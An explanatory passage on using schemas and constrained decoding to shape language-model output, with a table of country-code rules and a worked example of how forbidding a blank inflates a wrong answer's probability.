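Developers often make a model fill in a schema, which defines the fields and the form of each value. Constrained decoding can enforce the schema while the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists this method among the remedies for errors in code. The review also describes how code with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing, especially when it depends on private software that the model has hardly seen.

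The same is true of a table. For "Germny" in the seed table, stricter schemas rule out more wrong values, but none guarantees the right one:

| Rule for the country field | Wrong values it blocks | Wrong values it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | Numbers | Germany |
| Two capital letters | Germany | XQ, which is no country's code |
| A code from the official list | XQ | GE, the code for Georgia |

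A schema can turn a sensible blank into an error. Suppose a model reads "Austr." and gives a probability of 0.90 to "unknown", 0.06 to "AT" and 0.04 to "AU". If the schema permits only country codes, the program removes "unknown" and rescales the rest, which raises "AT" to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. The output no longer shows that "unknown" was the most likely answer, and anyone who uses 0.60 as p will be badly misled. A schema should therefore allow a blank, ideally with a field for the reason, and the program should record the probabilities before it removes any options.

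Even then, the model has to recognise when to leave a field blank. Hardi and colleagues based their baseline's prompt on the ARMS prompt, so it probably included the same instruction to leave a field empty rather than enter an invalid value. But without the permitted terms, the baseline could not identify which of its values were invalid.
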